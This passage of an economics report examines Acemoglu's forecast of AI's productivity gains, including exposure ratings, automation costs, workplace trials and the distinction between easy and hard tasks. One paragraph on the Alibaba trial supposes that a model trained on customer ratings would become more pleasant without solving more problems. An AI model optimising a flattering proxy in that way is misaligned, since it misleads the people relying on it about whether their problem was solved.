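For the doubling, the first term is 13.9%, the second subtracts 1.9 points, and the exact figure in logarithms is 12.1%. The correction is negative whenever σ is below 1, and it grows with the square of the gain. It also makes losses larger, because a scarce task takes a rising share of spending. Baqaee and Farhi found that corrections of this kind almost tripled the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

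The correction is small for Acemoglu's forecast, which uses a saving of about 27%. If that is a cut in costs, the formula's result is about 7% too low at a σ of 0.5, and if it is a rise in output per hour, the result is about a fifth too high. Correcting either error would still leave his estimate well below 1%. Korinek and colleagues compare the formula with the exact solution for a larger change, in which AI does 12% of workers' tasks by 2030 and cuts the cost of those tasks by about a third. The formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2%, and the exact solution gives 2.9%.

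### Tasks that AI cannot do

The correction matters much more for forecasts in which AI transforms the economy. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines did a group of tasks in unlimited quantities. If those tasks make up a share $s$ of GDP and the output of all other tasks stays the same, GDP is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Assuming that the cognitive work AI might take over is a third of GDP, unlimited amounts of it would raise GDP by 18% at the preferred σ of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple. The remaining tasks are called "weak links" because they limit how much GDP can rise, as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain.

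Their evidence for a low σ includes the share of US business income paid to computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, spending would have moved towards computers as they got cheaper. Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

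The 18% gain leaves out what workers freed by AI could produce in other tasks. In the two-task economy, unlimited paperwork adds only 25% to GDP if the clerks stop working and 56% if they all move to hands-on work. Similarly, if the cognitive workers, who are half of all labour in this example, moved into the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, GDP would rise by about 48% with no new capital, even at a σ of 0.3. Reallocation adds almost nothing when paperwork improves by 10%, but here it accounts for more than half of the gain. Since retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, the 18% is a better guide to the first years than to the eventual result.

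Whether a gain of this size counts as explosive growth depends on how fast it arrives. A 48% rise is about 4% a year over ten years, but 14% a year over three. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes this point against the bottleneck argument, since bottlenecks limit how high output can go but often still allow a large rise.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth and income over time, assuming that research improves machines, which in turn automate part of the research. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in US business generally, growth speeds up from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

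Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth cannot speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He still expects AI to be transformative and, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), accepts that its capabilities will keep growing very rapidly.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) use this kind of economic reasoning to argue against AI company staff who predict growth of 10% a year or more. They call such rates extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline. If US growth without AI would be about 2%, as Korinek and colleagues assume, that baseline implies that AI would add two or three percentage points a year, compared with about a tenth of a point in Acemoglu's estimate. Bottlenecks are therefore a reason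 to doubt the most dramatic forecasts, but they do little to support his estimate, which is low because he expects AI to affect few tasks profitably within the decade.

Other models predict fast economic growth well before full automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, a simulation with default settings gives growth above 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. The speed of this result surprised the research group. Growth above 30% requires AI to do 50% to 70% of tasks.

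A separate objection is that the formula counts only savings on existing work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that it omits the most important channels, and that wider use of computing in research could by itself double productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues find that research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even when AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. In their model, AI helps research mainly by making the economy richer, so a fixed share of GDP pays for more of it. They also leave out some feedback between research and automation, and say the result is probably a lower bound. Including research raises the estimate by an amount that depends on how directly AI can do the research.

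### Jobs that pay more than the market wage

Moving workers between tasks also affects economy-wide productivity when some jobs pay more than their workers could earn elsewhere, because an hour of work is then not worth the same in every task.

Suppose a share $s$ of GDP goes to tasks that AI takes over, the firm saves a proportion $\pi$ of the old cost, and the workers were earning $\mu$ times what they can earn elsewhere. The gain is then

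$$d\ln\text{TFP} = s\left[\pi - \left(1-\frac{1}{\mu}\right)\right]$$

In the earlier case of the £30 worker and the £25 machine, the firm saves a sixth of the wage and the worker loses a third of it. If such jobs were 3% of GDP, Hulten's formula would give a TFP gain of 0.5%, but the true result, after subtracting the workers' losses, would be a loss of 0.5%.

With Acemoglu's saving of 27%, even a wage premium of 10% would remove about a third of the gain from automation, and a premium of 37% would remove all of it. Firms tend to automate jobs with wage premiums first, so the average premium is probably higher among displaced workers than in the workforce as a whole. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this effect cancelled 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from US automation between 1980 and 2016.

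Whether AI will do the same is uncertain. The loss depends on how much of the pay in exposed jobs is a premium and how much reflects skills that workers can use elsewhere. The loss is also smaller when AI helps workers instead of replacing them, because fewer leave. Korinek and colleagues calculate that at a σ of 0.5, customers respond to the lower price by buying enough extra work to absorb about half of the labour that the tools save.

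## Scores of how many tasks AI can do

To use Hulten's formula, Acemoglu needs the share of GDP that goes to tasks AI makes cheaper. He estimates it at 4.6% over ten years by multiplying two numbers based on other researchers' work. AI could do or speed up about 20% of US work, measured by pay, and firms would profit from using it for about 23% of that. The TFP forecast is proportional to both numbers, so if firms would profit from using AI for all of the exposed work, the forecast would rise from 0.66% to 2.9%. The 20% derives from ratings that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023).

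### How GPT-4 rated 19,000 tasks

Eloundou and colleagues took 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated all the tasks, and people separately rated the smaller activities that make them up. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the other raters had reviewed model answers for the company, so they were mostly judging occupations unfamiliar to them.

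A task was directly exposed if somebody with only a chat window could save that much time. It was exposed with extra software if that person would also need a program built around the model, such as one that searches a company's files. At the lettings agency, writing an advertisement would count as directly exposed and showing a flat as unexposed. Answering a tenant's question about a thirty-page lease would need extra software, because Eloundou and colleagues assumed that a model alone could not handle documents longer than 2,000 words. Raters also had to mark a task as unexposed if it involved walking or using the hands, if it required a decision affecting someone's livelihood, or if they were in doubt.

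About 15% of tasks were directly exposed. With extra software, the share was 47% according to the human raters and 56% according to GPT-4. The gap is even wider for jobs. In the journal version of *GPTs are GPTs*, only 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks exposed to a model with a simple interface, but just over 46% do with extra software.

Human raters and GPT-4 marked almost the same share of tasks as directly exposed, 15% and 14%, but mostly chose different ones. They gave the same answer for 81% of tasks, compared with the 75% expected if both had chosen at random, which is high because so few tasks are marked. The published figures imply that the human raters marked only about a third of the tasks GPT-4 did. Agreement was much better when the ratings also counted what AI could do with extra software, with a correlation of 0.65 instead of 0.22. These errors matter less for an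 economy-wide total, where some of them cancel, than for predicting which occupations AI will affect.

### From ratings to 20% of pay

Acemoglu drops every task with a GPT-4 rating of 50% or less and weights each occupation by the total its workers earn. If an occupation's workers earn $10 billion a year and the remaining tasks make up 30% of their work, the occupation adds $3 billion to the total pay for exposed tasks. That total is about 20% of US pay.

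Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gets a much larger number from the same data. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and about 42% of US jobs qualify. A job with 60% of its activities exposed counts in full and one with 40% doesn't count at all, whereas Acemoglu adds up the tasks themselves.

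Neither cut-off comes from the theory, in which even a small saving counts. Eloundou and colleagues call their threshold of a 50% time saving somewhat arbitrary. Under it, a task on which AI saves 40% of the time scores zero. The score also holds quality fixed, so it leaves out tasks that AI would help people do better but no faster.

### Which exposed tasks are worth automating

The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 414 tasks in US businesses that such software might do, including checking products for defects and reading medical scans. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate the work has to be, estimated the cost of a system that accurate, and compared that cost over five years with the pay of the workers it would replace.

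Svanberg and colleagues use a bakery to show why a firm might not automate a task that AI can do. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a firm with five bakers on $48,000 each spends about $14,000 a year in wages on it. They assume that a typical AI system costs $1.77 million in engineering to build and $243,000 a year to maintain. Counting benefits as well as wages, a firm would need about 150 bakers to break even on those costs, before paying for data or computing.

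Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US businesses, and firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that. The median employee works in a firm too small to profitably automate almost any of these tasks. Varying the cost assumptions one at a time never raised the 23% share above 33%, so the result is fairly robust within the model. But the engineering cost comes from a single earlier forecasting project that used time series, not images. About 40% of the tasks also required higher accuracy than any in the cost data, so their costs are extrapolated.

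### Present costs or a ten-year horizon

Svanberg and colleagues calculated the 23% from 2022 wages and April 2023 cloud-computing prices, and say it holds "at today's costs". Acemoglu uses it as the share of exposed work that will be profitable to automate within ten years, which would be right only if costs barely fell.

Their simulations show how the share of vision work in which AI has the cost advantage grows as AI gets cheaper. If the cost of a system halves every year from 2022, the share reaches half by 2026. If the cost falls 10% a year, a rate Acemoglu called aggressive, the share is still below half in 2042. Both results fit a rule of thumb that the share rises about seven percentage points each time the cost halves. So does their finding that doubling the value of a system raises the share from 23% to 30%. Ten years of 10% declines would cut costs by 65%, or about one and a half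 halvings, so the share would reach roughly a third. The 4.6% should then be nearer 7% and the TFP forecast nearer 1%, even at Acemoglu's own rate of cost decline.

That calculation is rough and assumes that firms automate tasks as soon as doing so is profitable. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the same researchers expect a disruptive first phase, when firms automate the tasks already worth automating, and then a slower phase that depends on new business models or large falls in costs.

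### From images to text

Most of the work in Acemoglu's 20% involves language, and there are good reasons to expect AI to be profitable for a higher share of it than of vision tasks. Svanberg and colleagues point out that language skills carry over to new settings better than vision does, and that firms already hold a lot of text in emails and customer chats. A company that wants to recognise its own spare parts in photographs has to train a system on them, but a lettings agent can paste the details of a flat into a chatbot straight away.

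The chatbot's developer spreads its costs over millions of customers, and this scale greatly increases how much work is worth automating. In the computer vision estimates, a single system serving the whole US economy would raise the share to 88% of the exposed work. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such services would spread quickly in vision, because selling to many firms is expensive and firms may refuse to share their data. Those obstacles are smaller for a general chatbot, although one that must know a firm's products and customers still needs some of the same work.

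*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, lets firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. It finds that only about 11% of pay for vision tasks is worth automating at firm level, down from 23% in the earlier study. The option to automate part of a task can't make automation less attractive to a firm, so the fall probably reflects the new data on accuracy and complexity and a different way of counting partial automation.

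The table applies each estimate to Acemoglu's 20%.

| Assumption about vision systems | Exposed pay worth automating | Implied share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation allowed, each firm builds its own (Li and colleagues) | 11% | 2.2% |
| Each firm builds its own, 2023 costs (Svanberg and colleagues) | 23% | 4.6% |
| Free data and computing, small engineering team | 49% | 9.8% |
| One system shared by the whole economy | 88% | 17.6% |

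The TFP forecast would range from about 0.3% in the top row to 2.5% in the bottom one. Ready-made language tools are closer to the bottom of the table than to the row Acemoglu uses, but nobody has measured how much language work they can handle without adaptation. Svanberg and colleagues suggested this for future research.

### Falling prices

Model prices have fallen far faster than Acemoglu's rate of 10% a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, prices drop as far in five months as they would in ten years at 10%. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of yearly falls, ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

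Firms can also avoid paying for the newest systems. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

The price of the model was already a small part of the cost of automating a task. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that running a vision system costs no more than about 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaces, compared with about $35 for an hour of a baker's time, including benefits. Even when they assumed that data and computing were free, automation saved money on only 49% of exposed work, because firms still had to pay engineers to install and maintain the system. As models get cheaper, how fast the total cost falls depends increasingly on these other expenses.

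With a chatbot, the remaining cost is often users' working time. Suppose a lettings agent needs ten minutes to write a difficult email, or four minutes to check and correct a model's draft. Using the model reduces the cost of the email by 60% if the model is free and by very nearly 60% if it costs a few cents. A further 13-fold price cut changes almost nothing, whereas a more reliable model could shorten the checking to one minute. However, Li and colleagues find that although good accuracy can be fairly cheap to reach, going from good to nearly perfect may cost orders of magnitude more.

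AI could also reduce the other costs, especially by writing the software that connects a model to a firm's records. But when Svanberg and colleagues assumed engineering costs were 80% lower, the share worth automating rose to 33% at most. A 10% annual fall in total cost is therefore a defensible guess for systems that each firm has to build, but much too slow for tools it can buy by subscription.

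### Newer scores

Data on what people use AI for shows that the 2023 ratings were good at identifying where people would find a model useful. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that tasks rated as directly exposed account for 68% of the use of its own Claude models, although only about 15% of tasks have that rating. Unexposed tasks account for 3%. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, cites a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot with a similar result, a correlation of more than 0.7 between the ratings and use. Neither comparison measures how much of the exposed work people now do with AI, which depends on adoption.

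The level of the score is much less certain. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 rules to three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between raters. If Acemoglu's 20% were at the bottom of a range that wide, the top would be 72%, and if it were at the top, the bottom would be under 6%. The raters disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that mix mental and physical work.

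Schaal, by contrast, finds the method robust. He had models score the tasks in the same database on lasting features, such as how much data exists about each task and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. His scores have a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 ratings, and scores from different reasoning models correlate with one another at above 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because a correlation compares how raters rank tasks and isn't affected by one rater giving higher scores throughout. The ranking is enough for studying which occupations AI affects most, but Acemoglu's forecast depends on how high the scores are, and the evidence for that is weakest.

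The 2023 ratings are also dated. Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models in 2026 scored about 26% higher than GPT-4 on a general index of capability, and the 2,000-word limit no longer applies. Some newer measures test AI directly instead of asking raters to imagine what it could do. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and in 2025 the best agents completed only 2.5% of them acceptably. Finishing a whole project is much harder than halving the time a worker needs, so this result doesn't contradict a score of 15% or 50%. The index has the advantage that researchers can repeat the test as models improve.

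Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would use AI, and attempts to add dates to such scores have had to assume them. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) multiply AI's ability at each task by the share of the workflow an agent can cover and by an adoption curve, which supplies the dates. They predict that 93% of the 236 occupations they study will face at least moderate risk in San Francisco by 2030. By then the curve reaches 91% of its scale there but only 69% in New York, so the same job scores about a quarter lower in New York.

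### Replacing workers or helping them

Exposure scores treat each task in a job as independent of the others and don't separate automation from task complementarity. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish the two, so translation gets the same score whether AI doubles a translator's speed or replaces the translator. Svanberg and colleagues count only systems good enough to replace the person doing the task. Acemoglu's 4.6% is therefore the product of a share that covers both kinds of change and a share that covers replacement alone. The 23% leaves out work in which AI is worth using as an assistant but not as a substitute, which is another reason to think it is too low.

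Whether AI automates a task fully or only partly matters for wages, and Li and colleagues suggest that this depends on scale. When each firm builds its own vision system, most of the saving comes from automating part of a task and keeping a worker for the rest. When many firms share one system, better models become affordable, and firms that adopt them typically automate the large majority of the task.

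## Experiments on how much AI saves, and the split between easy and hard tasks

Hulten's formula requires an average cost saving as well as a share of GDP. Acemoglu estimates that AI saves 14.4% of the cost of a task, based on a 27% saving in labour costs. His evidence comes from studies of generative AI in programming, writing and customer service, all first released as drafts in 2023. The newest tool studied was the early 2023 version of ChatGPT.

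### Three early studies

The largest effect was in programming. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers through the hiring site Upwork and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. A program counted as finished when it passed twelve automatic tests, and pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed. Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a saving of 55.8%.

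The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The authors note that they did not measure code quality and that a standard exercise differs from work on a large shared project.

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran an online experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers. Each completed two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT for the second task. They finished it 11 minutes faster than the other group's average of 27 minutes, a reduction of about 40%. Experienced professionals in the same occupations, who did not know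 which texts involved ChatGPT, gave the ChatGPT group grades 18% higher.

The participants mostly left the work to the chatbot. A third of the group with access said they submitted its first answer unedited. Those who reported making edits spent about three minutes editing after pasting in the text, and those who edited longer did not get better grades.

ChatGPT's effect on the people who used it was larger than 40%, because a fifth of those with access chose not to use it and some people in the other group used it anyway. But the tasks suited a chatbot unusually well, since they required clear, fairly generic prose, no knowledge of a particular firm or its customers, and little fact-checking. Noy and Zhang expected the direct effect in the wider economy to be somewhat smaller.

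*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-service agents doing their normal jobs. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. It raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. Acemoglu used the 14% figure from the paper's 2023 draft. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best agents became slightly faster and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

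The company introduced the assistant in stages, mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter, and managers chose who got it and when, so this study was not a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output after the assistant arrived with the change among agents who did not yet have it. If managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway, the estimated effect of AI would be too large.

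The agents chosen to get the assistant were better from the start. They solved 2.0 problems an hour before they got it, while those who never got it solved 1.7. Adjusting for lasting differences between agents, and for how long each had been in the job, cuts the estimated gain from 24% to 15%. The company also ran a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents, which gave similar results. But the researchers had no record of which agents were in its control group, so they had to compare the treated agents with everyone else. The evidence for a gain of around 15% is therefore good, although it comes from one firm.

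### From 27% to 14.4%

Acemoglu's 27% saving is the average of the 40% saving in writing and the 14% gain in customer service, and leaves out programming. Including programming would raise the average to about 37% and the TFP forecast from 0.66% to about 0.9%.

Noy and Zhang's 40% is the time saved per task, while the customer-service study's 14% is the extra output per hour. A given percentage cut in time per task raises output per hour by a larger percentage, so the table gives all three results in both units.

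| Work | Time saved per task | Extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 56% | 126% |
| Writing | 40% | 67% |
| Customer service (2023 draft) | 12% | 14% |
| Average of writing and customer service | 26% | 40% |

The formula requires a cost saving, so the time column is the right one to use. The mixed average of 27% is only one percentage point too high, and correcting it would lower the forecast to about 0.64%.

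The saving also applies only to workers' time, but a task uses offices and equipment too. Acemoglu therefore multiplies the 27% by labour's share of costs, which he takes to be about 53%, and gets a total cost saving of 14.4%. Suppose an advertisement costs the lettings agency £10, of which £5.30 is the agent's time and £4.70 is the office, the laptop and other capital. If AI cuts the time by 27%, the agency saves about £1.40.

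That calculation assumes the other £4.70 stays the same. If agents who need fewer hours also need fewer desks and laptops, the whole cost falls by 27%, and the TFP forecast becomes 1.2%. The smaller saving is more plausible in the first years, when the agency already has its office, than over a decade, when it can move to a smaller one.

### Later trials of AI at work

Later trials have mostly found smaller savings than the programming experiment. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, every later study of a broader group of developers found savings below 55%. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a company, developers with AI tools finished about 21% faster. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites three field experiments at large firms in which a coding assistant raised the number of tasks developers completed,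 most of all for the less experienced.

In a 2025 trial, the research group METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they already knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Participants in the Copilot experiment instead underestimated their gain, putting it at 35% when the measured gain was 56%. Such errors are a reason for caution about savings that workers report in surveys, such as the 3.8% of working time that *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found in Korea.

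Differences between the two programming trials probably explain much of the gap. The freelancers wrote a small program from scratch, following a one-page specification. METR's developers were changing large codebases that they knew well and the AI tools of early 2025 handled less well, so they had less to gain from suggestions and more to correct.

No single average summarises this research well, because the studies measured different things. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised. Nine measured the time to finish a task, four counted the changes that developers submitted and one counted lines of code. Developers who submit more changes haven't necessarily saved time, since AI can also lead them to split their work into smaller pieces.

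The largest recent trial in customer service found much smaller time savings than the study Acemoglu used. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 recently hired agents, chosen at random, for four weeks in early 2024. The agents handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by chat, and the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access finished their chats 1.1% faster.

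Most agents used the suggestions in only a minority of chats, so the effect of access is a poor measure of the effect of use. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions shortened a chat by 4.1%. This is the figure to compare with 27%, because Acemoglu's 4.6% of GDP includes only the work on which firms would use AI.

In the same trial, using the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify the customer's problem by 27.6%, which is very close to Acemoglu's figure. But that step took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. Much of the rest was time that AI could not shorten, such as when an agent had to contact the seller or get approval for a refund. Timing only the step that AI helps with would have shown a saving seven times larger than the one for the whole chat.

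The trial's 4.1% is a low estimate of what AI saves in customer service as a whole, for two reasons. First, agents handled between two and three chats at once, so shorter chats are only part of the gain. In the US study, chats became 8.5% shorter but agents solved 15% more problems an hour, because they could also handle more chats at the same time. Second, Alibaba's customers had to go through a chatbot before they reached a person, and the trial could not measure what the chatbot saved by dealing with the simplest problems.

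Larger effects appear when people do a self-contained exercise. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Participants did better with the assistant, and those with less education gained substantially more.

The forecast depends heavily on which study is used. With the other numbers unchanged, a 4% saving in labour costs implies a TFP gain of 0.1% over the decade, a 21% saving implies 0.5%, and the 55.8% from the Copilot experiment implies 1.4%. Savings have tended to be smaller in more realistic settings, which supports Acemoglu's decision to leave out the Copilot result and suggests that the 27% he used was on the high side for the tools of the time.

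But this research is slow. The customer-service study in Acemoglu's average appeared in a journal in 2025, more than four years after the firm started using the tool, and the Alibaba paper covers an assistant from early 2024. Better models should cut the time people spend checking, but they will do little to cut the time agents spend waiting for sellers to reply unless firms also reorganise the work around them.

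### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu has a different reason for thinking the 27% is too high. The early experiments covered tasks that AI can learn easily, and he expects smaller savings when AI spreads to harder ones. An easy-to-learn task has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link between the worker's actions and the result. In a hard-to-learn task, the right action depends on many details of the situation, and nobody can say with confidence afterwards whether it was right.

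At the lettings agency, writing advertisements is fairly easy to learn because the agency can count how many enquiries each one brings in. Mentioning the garden, for example, usually brings in more. Choosing between two applicants is harder to learn because the agency finds out only months later whether the tenant it chose pays the rent, and it never finds out how the other applicant would have behaved.

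Acemoglu argues that when a task has a clear measure of success, a model can learn what works and may become better than the people who do the task now. On other tasks, he argues, the model can only learn from what people did in similar cases, so it will tend to perform about as well as an average worker. It may still save some time, but much less.

To find out how much exposed work is easy or hard for AI to learn, Acemoglu classified the tasks in the O*NET database by the verbs in their descriptions, their broader work activities and clusters of related topics. He judged about 73% of the exposed work to be easy. He kept the 27% saving for the easy work and assumed 7%, about a quarter as much, for the rest. This lowers the average saving to just under 22% of labour costs and the TFP forecast to 0.53%.

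No experiment supports the assumed 7% saving on hard tasks, but the forecast isn't very sensitive to it. The TFP gain would be 0.48% if AI saved nothing on hard tasks and 0.66% if it saved as much on them as on easy ones. The classification would matter much more if AI turned out to save more than 27% on the tasks Acemoglu counts as hard.

The experiments also fit Acemoglu's definition of easy tasks less neatly than his argument requires. Noy and Zhang's study had no objective test of a good press release. Three people graded each text, and the correlation between two graders of the same text was only 0.44. ChatGPT nevertheless saved more time there than the assistant did in customer service, where the measure of success was much clearer. The assistant's developers trained it on past conversations labeled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. But the customer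 service work was not simple, since chats averaged about 40 minutes and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

### Diagnosing a persistent cough

Acemoglu's example of a hard-to-learn task is diagnosing the cause of a persistent cough. Possible causes include an infection, asthma, a medicine and a tumour. The doctor has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, and the patient may recover without anyone learning the cause.

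A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 tested AI on work of this kind. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system in which several AI models act as a panel of doctors. They start with little information about a simulated patient, ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

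These gaps are far larger than an assumed saving of 7% would suggest. If a wrong diagnosis is worth nothing, getting 83 cases right instead of 36 for the same money cuts the cost of a correct diagnosis by 57%. The same calculation for the emergency cases gives a 41% cut. The real saving would be smaller, because the physicians were generalists and a hospital would normally pass the hardest cases to specialists or a team. Someone also has to examine the patient, and accuracy alone does not show how much of a doctor's time the system would save.

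Someone who shares Acemoglu's view can reply that simulated cases have known answers. A case gets into a medical journal because doctors eventually found the cause, so its file contains the evidence for it. Many real patients have no such file, because they describe their symptoms badly, miss appointments or have several things wrong at once. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation also did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should show how much of the advantage holds with real patients.

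The reply is good, but it answers only part of the argument. Only the examiners knew the answers, and the AI had to deal with the same confusing symptoms as the physicians. Its success is therefore evidence that AI can do well even when the link from action to result is complicated. The simulation differed from a clinic mainly in having a reliable way to mark each diagnosis right or wrong, which is Acemoglu's other criterion.

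### An observable result or a simple link

Mathematics is a better test because it separates the two criteria. The link between one line of a proof and the final result is complicated, and a mathematician may work for years on an approach that fails. But the result is easy to observe, because a proof checker such as Lean checks every logical step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, that an AI system had settled a long-open question about quantum computing with a proof that Lean has certified. If a task had to have both of Acemoglu's features to be easy for AI to learn, research mathematics would be among the hardest tasks.

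An observable result has therefore been a much better guide to where AI does well than a simple link between action and result. One reason is that a developer can let a model try a problem thousands of times and reinforce whatever leads to success. This works even if nobody can explain how the model succeeded, as long as the measure of success is reliable. Programming has such a measure because software can test code automatically, as it did in the Copilot experiment.

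The Alibaba trial shows why the measure a model learns from has to be reliable as well as observable. Customers gave higher ratings to agents who used the assistant, but they came back with the same problem within three days just as often. A model that learned from the ratings would become more pleasant to talk to without solving more problems. Among the agents with the best ratings before the trial, ratings fell and customers came back more often. These agents spent longer away in other chats when they used the assistant, and Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the way they worked.

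Even when an examiner can observe the result of a task, the worker can't always check it at the time. *When the Scaffold Stays On* also cites a trial with management consultants, who were 19% less likely to find the correct solution when they used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities. The task had a right answer, but many consultants evidently couldn't tell that the model's answer was wrong. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) gave people an AI model to help them study a technical subject. Performance rose on average, but people who were poor at questioning the model and checking its answers gained little or did worse. Neither their grades nor what they already knew predicted who would benefit.

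Cost savings therefore depend partly on how easily someone can check the work, which doesn't always match Acemoglu's division between easy and hard tasks. AI could save far more than 7% on work that is complicated but easy to check, such as fixing a fault in a program. It may save little on a task that looks simple, such as summarising a lease, if a property agent has to go over every summary in case it left out a clause.

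Hard tasks can also become easy ones if someone records how they turn out. The software company could train its assistant because it had recorded how millions of chats ended. A hospital that followed up every patient with a cough and recorded the cause would give a model similar data to learn from. The lettings agency could record which tenants paid their rent, although it still wouldn't know whether the applicants it turned away would have paid.

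## Productivity forecasts built on the formula

Acemoglu gets his forecast by multiplying four numbers:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 = 0.0066$$

The forecast is the product of four numbers: the share of US work exposed to AI, the part of that work where using AI is profitable, the saving in labour cost there, and labour's share of the total cost. It implies that TFP will be 0.66% higher after ten years than without AI, or about 0.07% a year. The first three numbers multiply to 1.2%, the share of all labour costs that AI saves, which is equivalent to about half an hour of a 40-hour week.

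Treating easy and hard tasks separately changes only the saving, which becomes an average of 27% on about 73% of the work and 7% on the rest:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.535 \times (0.726 \times 0.27 + 0.274 \times 0.07) = 0.0053$$

Acemoglu considers 0.53% the more reasonable estimate. The 0.71% in his April 2024 draft comes from the first multiplication with a labour share of 57%.

Acemoglu tests two more optimistic assumptions, adding the Copilot experiment to the average saving and raising the 23% to 30%. Each lifts the TFP gain to about 0.9%. Together they would give about 1.2%, though he doesn't combine them.

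Acemoglu calls 0.66% an upper bound because his calculation leaves out two factors that could make the gain smaller. One is slow adoption, since fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. The other is that firms have to reorganise before a new technology raises productivity, so productivity follows a J-shaped path, with little gain at first and more later. One study he cites predicts that the flat part of the curve lasts at least 20 years for digital technologies.

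The adoption figure is weak evidence, because it predates ChatGPT and comes from a time when using AI usually meant building a system. The J-curve is a better argument, but neither shows that 0.66% is a ceiling, because the 23% reflects 2023 costs and the sum leaves out several ways AI could raise productivity.

### The GDP forecast

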